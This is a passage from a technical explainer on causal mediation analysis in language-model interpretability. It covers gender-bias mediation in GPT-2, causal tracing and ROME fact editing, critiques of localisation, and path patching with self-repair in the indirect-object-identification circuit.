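The mediator is one head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps "she" in the prompt but gives the head the weights it had with "he". To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt to "he" but keeps the head's weights from "she". In both cases, the vectors that the head combines using these weights still come from the current run, so the experiment tests changes in how the head distributes its attention,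 not changes in the vectors themselves.

The direct effect for a single head also includes all the effects that pass through the other heads. It is therefore large for nearly every head, and is weak evidence about whether attention matters.

### Three datasets and five model sizes

The neuron experiments used 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", with 169 professions, which makes 2,873 prompts. The head experiments used two existing collections of pronoun puzzles. Winobias supplied 160 sentences in one part and 130 in another, and Winogender supplied 44. These are the average total effects, including those of a GPT-2 small with random weights instead of trained ones:

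| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 12 × 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distil | 82 million | 6 × 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 million | 12 × 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 million | 24 × 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 × 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 48 × 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

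The random network's small effects indicate that the preference comes from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The results on the puzzles fit this fairly well, but only XL shows a clearly larger effect on the professions.

Vig and colleagues calculated the figures for the puzzles after dropping the sentences with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the rest. Without this filter, the Winobias effect of GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12, and that of the distilled model from 0.12 to 0.01. The filter is reasonable when the aim is to locate the bias, because it keeps sentences that show it, but the filtered averages overstate how biased the models are.

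### A few heads and a few neurons

In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect on Winobias as changing all 144. Vig and colleagues picked the heads greedily, each time adding the one that raised the joint indirect effect most. The first six all came from layers 4 and 5. In the random network, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when added, so their contributions partly cancel out.

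The strongest heads also seem to have different roles. In the example with the nurse and the farmer, one head in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another in the same layer attends to the words just after that candidate, and a head in layer 4 attends to the other candidate.

Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these were in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or the first layer.

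The location of the effects depended on the test, however. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread over all layers. The researchers took this to suggest that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, though "they" could also have been plural.

Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict the next word, showed the same concentration in their attention heads. Results for BERT-family models, which fill in blanks, depended on how Vig and colleagues scored continuations of several words.

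### Adding up the parts

Changing all attention heads at once had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently. The gap was much larger for neurons, which they call synergy. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3.

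Much of that synergy may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio, because such changes compound. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, regardless of what the others did, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 131, an effect of 130. On a logarithmic scale, where the outcome is the logit difference between "he" and "she", the effects of these neurons would add up.

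The logarithm of GPT-2 small's joint change is 4.7, close to the 4.0 from the separate effects. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over sentences and the same information reappears in successive layers. Still, it gives little reason to think that the neurons amplify one another.

The joint effect of all neurons also equals the total effect by definition, because replacing every number that represents "nurse", from the embedding upwards, with the numbers for "man" is the same as replacing the word. There is therefore no separate direct effect.

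Attention weights account for only part of the influence of "he". In every model except the distilled one, the indirect effect through all heads together was larger than the direct effect, so most of the influence passed through the attention weights. The rest may come from the pronoun itself, if "he" makes "was caring" less likely regardless of what the sentence is about.

### Why near-additivity was a surprise

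For the strongest heads, and for all heads together, the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total. This always happens in a linear model, but GPT-2 is highly nonlinear. With effects defined as above, the sum is exact for a sentence if

Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)

The left side is the effect of the head's weights when the prompt contains "he", and the right side is their effect when it contains "she". For the two to be equal, the interaction has to be zero.

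Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every head and every Winobias sentence and fitted a line, with a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00. The line accounted for 78% of the variance, so the average interaction was small but individual cases could be far from the line. Many of the points also agree automatically, because a head that hardly matters has both sides near zero and a direct effect nearly equal to the total effect. The agreement is therefore informative only for the few heads that do matter and for all of them jointly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later attributed the agreement to how little changes when one pronoun replaces another.

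*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) cites VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's definition of the effects as log odds ratios, under which the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect even with interactions. The sum is exact because the definition pairs a pure direct effect with a total indirect effect; the logarithm only turns the product of their ratios into a sum.

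### The same sentence under both conditions

No one can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. This problem doesn't arise with GPT-2, because an experimenter can run the same sentence through the model with "nurse", with "man", and with any mixture of the internal states those two words produce. The experimenter can therefore calculate Y(0, M(1)) directly, without needing Pearl's conditions for estimating it from data.

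The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about bias also objected that Vig and colleagues hadn't stated the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. The reviewer suspected that residual connections could violate this assumption. That worry seems misplaced for a single pair of prompts, because overwriting a neuron cuts it off from whatever caused its value, so a common cause of the neuron and the output can't distort the result. Information that bypasses the neuron along the residual stream is part of the direct effect.

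One objection to natural effects is that they combine incompatible states. An experimenter can put a network into such a mixed state and calculate the effect exactly, but a weaker form of the objection still applies because perhaps no ordinary text would ever produce that state.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use two neurons to prove that combining values from different texts can produce a pair that never normally occurs. Suppose the neurons' joint values always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and one text gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first text and the second neuron's value from the second text gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found values outside the normal range in practice with three common intervention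 methods.

An unnatural patched state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues built small networks in which such a state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the output still appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. The measured effect is then correct for the patched run but misleading about how the model normally works.

### From tested prompts to a general claim

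When researchers say that ten heads mediate gender bias in GPT-2, they usually mean the claim to cover sentences they haven't tested, which again requires assumptions.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, accept that a component's effect can be computed exactly for a fixed input and corruption. But when they computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to supply the right name, the effects varied widely between inputs of the same kind. An average over a dataset is therefore an estimate with sampling error, and they recommend resampling the dataset many times, with replacement, to see how much the result varies.

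The templates in the gender study vary a lot too. With "man" as the subject, "he" was between 3 and 55 times as likely as "she", depending only on the template. Resampling the 2,873 prompts would show the uncertainty for sentences like these, but not what happens in other kinds of sentence. Another NeurIPS reviewer raised this problem with the example "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", in which several words besides "nurse" carry a stereotype. Vig and colleagues also warn that a limited set of English templates, with two genders, can't cover all cases.

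There is evidence that such extrapolation often fails. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are small sets of components and connections meant to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when everything else is corrupted. They wrote variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on the other variants. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one of the two worked in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

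In one task, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and then answers a question about one box. A circuit found with questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth. Some of the failures may be slight, since Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure.

Mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset also produced a single circuit that did well on both, so good average performance doesn't show that the model handles all the examples in the same way.

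Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching supports a claim about the average change in the output over the tested prompts. Patching doesn't establish that the patched components are the only ones that could produce the change, or that the result carries over to new prompts. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

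Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt are largely unverifiable. That seems too cautious for claims about setting a specific neuron to a specific value, because we can run the model once with that change and see the result. But they are right about claims involving concepts. Nobody can directly compute what GPT-2 would have written if it had "thought of the nurse as a man", since that requires knowing which activations represent the thought.

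Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching doesn't switch on dormant parallel pathways.
- The metric captures the property of interest.

The first matters for the claim that a set of heads is the whole mechanism, but a researcher who reports only the effect of one head can do without it. The last is the weak point of the nurse example, because the metric there mixes a stereotype with correct grammar.

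Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 10 well-known papers, though 6 discussed them in part. They report the same for 30 more papers, but that count is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details.

### Topic as a confounder

Suppose political prompts activate a certain neuron and also draw more toxic replies. Someone comparing political prompts with gardening prompts could conclude that the neuron produces toxicity, when it only responds to political content. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this in two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini.

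They had the models complete prompts from a toxicity dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of one model's replies and 5.2% of the other's as toxic. They used automatic clustering to sort the prompts into three topics. They recorded ordinary runs instead of patching, and weighted them so that topic was no longer associated with the prompts' other properties. They then estimated each MLP's indirect effect with and without the weighting. With it, the effects on toxicity were spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

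The experiments are preliminary. The topics were crude, their toxicity rates differed by only about one or two percentage points, and nobody tested whether removing the suspected MLPs reduced toxicity. The prompt is also a language model's only input, so a topic can influence the reply only through the prompt's words. The correction therefore separates one aspect of the prompt from another, rather than removing an outside cause as it would in a study of patients.

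Patching with matched prompts avoids much of the problem, because replacing one word leaves the rest of the sentence, and usually its topic, unchanged. But if the prompts differ in more than the property of interest, a real effect may be attributed to the wrong property. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the gender and also removes an occupation. A neuron that responds to occupations would take a new value in the "man" run, and copying that value might shift the pronoun. Repeating the test with "woman" would help separate the effects of gender and occupation, since that swap also removes the occupation but keeps the gender stereotypically associated with nurses.

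## Factual recall in GPT models: corrupting the input and restoring one state

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model must get the city from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of causal mediation analysis called causal tracing to find where in the model this happens. They corrupted the subject of the sentence ("The Space Needle") with random noise, then tested which internal states brought the answer back when restored to their original values.

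### Three runs of one prompt

- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the experimenter saves every hidden state, meaning the value of the residual stream at each token after each layer.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, the experimenter starts from the same noisy embeddings, overwrites one hidden state with its clean value, and lets the model compute everything after it.

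With P for the probability of the correct answer, the effects are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(corrupted, with that state restored) − P(corrupted)

The second is the state's isolation score, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect because a clean value goes into a corrupted run. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and repeated each prompt with ten noise samples. With noise a third as large, the total effect was too small to divide among mediators.

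### What the noise leaves alone

Causal tracing resembles corrupting everything except one feature, but it adds noise only to the subject's tokens. The words "is in downtown" enter the model intact, so it can still predict that a city should come next. Any tokens before the subject have the same states in all three runs, because attention in GPT models covers only the current and earlier tokens.

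The model also recomputes everything after the restored state. Later heads and MLPs can use the clean value, and the state's measured effect includes the results. However, the other subject tokens are still noisy, and heads in lower layers have already carried noisy information about the subject to the rest of the sentence.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so when layer 15 scores high, that layer or any earlier one could have supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at once.

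### An early site and a late site

They used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. These are the largest average effects at the last token of the subject:

| What the experimenter restores | Centre of the peak | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
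|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | layer 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |

A second group of strong effects appeared in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. Attention mattered most there, and restoring ten layers of it around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%. This late site was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that token, so restoring that state must bring back the whole answer. The early site was the new finding, and its position makes sense because the last token of a name is the first place where the model has processed the whole name.

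The most influential location varies considerably between prompts. Choosing the best ten MLP layers and the best token for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. In the prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title.

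### Holding the MLPs at their corrupted values

To test whether the MLPs are needed, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state at a subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. This measures the path-specific effect through paths that avoid those MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So restoring an early state helps only because later MLPs process it, and the higher-layer states already contain what the MLPs would have added.

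Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a higher layer has fewer MLPs above it to freeze. But it also has fewer attention layers above it, and freezing the attention outputs did not produce the pattern. That comparison makes the freezing result better evidence for the MLPs' role than the effects in the table.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers act as a memory. They take in an encoding of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in the upper layers copies to the end of the prompt.

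### Noise or a different landmark

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such results depend on the method of corruption. Instead of adding noise, one can swap the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

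Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that no real text produces. Another likely reason is that a swap measures only how a state helps distinguish Paris from Rome, while noise also removes information the two landmarks share. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible but don't dismiss the results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) corrupts the subject in another way, by masking it. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked words during training, so a masked subject is not an unusual input for them.

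The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. *PRISM Edit* (2026) studied facts that change over time, and corrupted the subject and the date separately to get a map of effects for each.

### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also compared two outcome measures. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

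| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Restoring the state at the last subject token has the largest effect on probability, as Meng and colleagues reported. But when the input is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, restoring the middle tokens has a larger effect. The finding that recall happens at the last subject token therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

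A change in the logit difference barely affects the probability when the difference is far from zero, the point at which the answer flips. Suppose only two answers are possible and the logit difference in the corrupted run is −6. Restoring a middle token raises it to −3, and restoring the last token raises it to 0. On the logit scale, the last token has twice the effect of the middle one (6 against 3). The corresponding probabilities of the correct answer are 0.2%, 4.7% and 50%, so on the probability scale the last token has eleven times the effect.

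Measuring effects by probability can also hide states that work against the answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring a state could then lower that probability by at most 0.001, however strongly the state favoured another city. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason.

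Last, they restored MLPs one at a time, added up the effects within each window of adjacent layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the whole window at once. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak of the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sum. The MLPs therefore interact, perhaps because restoring a window keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers, or because the layers perform one computation together. Either way, the 6.6 points in the earlier table are the joint effect of ten layers and can't be divided among them.

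### Editing a fact where tracing locates it

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues built an editing method for this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one first searches for an MLP output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then replaces W with

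W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying this new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it keeps the change to other outputs small.

Edits at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL made the new, false answer more probable than the true one for nearly every fact, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which matches the average tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are located there.

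Hase and colleagues checked whether the match holds fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored five MLP layers and recorded the fraction of the total effect that came back. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored the edit by

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If tracing locates a fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts with a high tracing effect there.

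Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% must come from the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

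Tracing helped most when the goal of the edit was to make the model give the true answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly what tracing itself does. Even then, it added only about 3 points when the editing method was ordinary fine-tuning.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers contribute. That seems right, because tracing puts an original value back into a corrupted run and measures how much of the answer it restores, while editing puts a new value into an intact run and needs only a value strong enough to change the answer. Editing can therefore succeed at a layer that contributes nothing to the fact. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, which is also the best token to edit on average.

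### Replies to the mismatch

The experiments in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) concerned attention heads that supposedly control whether a model answers truthfully. Out of 24 single heads picked at random, five allowed an edit as effective as one spread over 16 heads, and none of the five stood out when probed for truth. If edits work equally well in several unrelated places, a successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made, which weakens the confirmation that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME.

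Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, attribute the mismatch to redundancy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name. The chosen layers passed the name along from one to the next, while the layers between them received states from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. For the name's tokens, this method comes closer than causal tracing to corrupting everything else.

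On average, about five of Llama's 32 layers were enough, and seven of Qwen's 36. In about 80% of cases, a different set of layers also worked, usually a longer one deeper in the network. A fact with two routes has no single location, and an edit can succeed at any stage that the name has to pass through. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the second route in ordinary runs. The second route's depth also depended on the corruption. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same name instead of Bill Gates's, the second route in Llama ended on average at layer 18 rather than 14.

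Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but not about localisation in general. They fine-tuned only selected components of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the facts the models recall, such as which sport an athlete plays. Selecting components by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

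They had more success editing the MLPs that look up the fact, which they found by studying intermediate steps instead of the final answer. For athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose quickly. For other facts, they chose the MLPs with the largest effect on the components that extract the answer. These edits held up better when the question was multiple choice, and the models relearned the old facts more slowly. This suggests that knowing where a fact is stored can help to change it durably. It doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit worked immediately.

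### Later repetitions

The average pattern has held up fairly well. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models of similar size. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mostly due to MLPs, although the effects in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with this site, so they chose layers by trying out edits.

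That procedure is safer, but *Moir* (2026), another editing method, still used causal tracing to pick the layers for six models.

Results for individual prompts are much less stable. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the tracing on grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The division between early MLPs and late attention disappeared. It was also missing for many facts, so its absence isn't specific to grammar.

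The layer identified can also depend on the prompt's wording. In a demonstration of the tool *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all with the answer "Paris", gave layers 16, 12 and 20.

Niu and colleagues also doubt that ROME changes knowledge. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. Niu and colleagues recommend studying whole circuits, including attention, and reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it.

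Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, repeated the method on SpiritLM, a version of the language model Llama 2 trained further on speech. They turned Meng and colleagues' prompts into synthetic speech, located the subject in each recording, and added noise to the matching speech tokens. They compared the effects for speech and text over 754 prompts.

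The results with text were nearly identical to those of the original Llama 2. Speech produced far weaker and more diffuse effects, though they were still visible around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that speech activates the recall mechanism less readily than text.

The experiment can't rule out more mundane explanations. A speech recogniser got 19% of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong, and Modica and colleagues say that an imperfect mapping between speech and text tokens could have weakened the effects. A name that takes two or three tokens in text also takes many more in speech, so restoring one state at a time may recover only a small part of it.

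## Completing a sentence with the right name: effects along a single path

GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how information about the names passes from one attention head to the next. Causal tracing can't show this, because restoring a state measures the combined effect of everything that later depends on it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head on another along a particular path.

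The outcome was the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't show which name should come next.

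### The heads that find "Mary"

One can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do something similar. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
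| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
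| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little until the name movers are missing |

The signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly about position. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. When they instead used outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell only to 2.45.

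The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside these heads' roles was set to average values, but it is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect of a sender, which is one head, on one or more receivers. A receiver can be an input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

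1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Let the MLPs and normalisation layers recompute, and save the values that would reach the receivers.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receivers with the values from step 3. Everything after them responds as usual.

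The change in the logit difference is the sender's effect through those receivers. The freezing in step 3 prevents the sender's change from reaching a receiver through another head.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it, so the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. For example, when head 9.6 is the sender, head 10.7 in the next layer keeps the output it had when 9.6 was intact, so the result excludes 10.7's response to the change.

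Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. Corrupting the direct paths to the logits from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, greatly lowered the logit difference, while corrupting the direct paths from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as receivers, because a head's query helps determine where it attends, and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the S-inhibition heads as receivers, they found the duplicate token and induction heads.

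### Copying the shared parts of the graph

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give every path its own copy of the input, duplicating any part of the network that several paths share:

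output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. An experimenter corrupts just the path through f₀ and then f₁ by changing x₃ and leaving the other copies alone.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting only x₃ gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so removing this path lowers the output by 8. Keeping only x₃ clean gives 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, compared with 0 when everything is corrupted, so the path alone adds 4.

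This is Pearl's path-specific effect, in which some arrows carry the new value and others carry the old one. When only x₃ is corrupted, f₀ passes 0 to f₁ and 2 to the output. A variable that has to take two values in this way is called a recanting witness, and it makes path-specific effects impossible to measure in patients. The effect can be measured in a network because the experimenter can compute f₀ twice.

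Wang and colleagues corrupted only one path at a time, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted every path outside a chosen set to test whether that set is enough. They applied this to induction, the tendency to repeat what followed a word earlier in the text. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", their small two-layer model predicts "bad". The standard explanation is that one head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses this record to find what followed the earlier "so".

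That explanation was correct but left out most of what the induction heads do. Keeping only its paths clean accounted for 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 73.5% after the researchers added other paths, including ones for longer matches and for a tendency to repeat certain words regardless of context.

A set of paths can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that determine an answer by majority vote. If there are five, any three of them reproduce the answer, so the test wouldn't reveal the other two.

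### When a later head responds

A head's direct effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing the head and letting the rest of the model respond. Suppose the logit difference is 3. One head adds 2 to it directly, and a later head subtracts 1.5 in response to the first. If we remove the first head and freeze the later one, the difference falls to 1, so the direct effect is 2. If we let the later head respond, it stops subtracting 1.5 and the difference falls only to 2.5, so the first head's whole effect, or removal effect, is 0.5.

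*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. Here, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

The same three numbers can come from a different mechanism. The later head might contribute nothing while the first head is intact and add 1.5 when the first head is missing. In the table, the other components contribute 2.5 in the left column and 1 in the right column.

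| Logit difference | Later head opposes the first | Later head replaces the first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 3 |
| First head removed, later head frozen | 1 | 1 |
| First head removed, later head responds | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the later head removed | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both heads removed | 2.5 | 1 |

Removing the first head gives the same results in both columns, so to tell the mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to remove the later head as well or look at what it contributes in the intact model.

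### Removing all the name movers at once

Since each group in the circuit had several similar heads, Wang and colleagues wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three they had found with averages. This should have severely impaired the model, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had added a little to the logit difference were now its main sources, while the negative name movers reduced it less and head 10.7 even increased it. They chose eight heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both.

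Both mechanisms in the table seem to occur here. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 suppresses copying in all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so there is less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after the name movers were removed.

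Backup heads respond in the other way. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. When the name movers are missing, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text. These heads begin to do so in this task too if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A simpler explanation than that they developed specifically as backups is that several heads can copy names, and in these prompts the earlier ones have usually done so already.

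### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the word the model ranked first.

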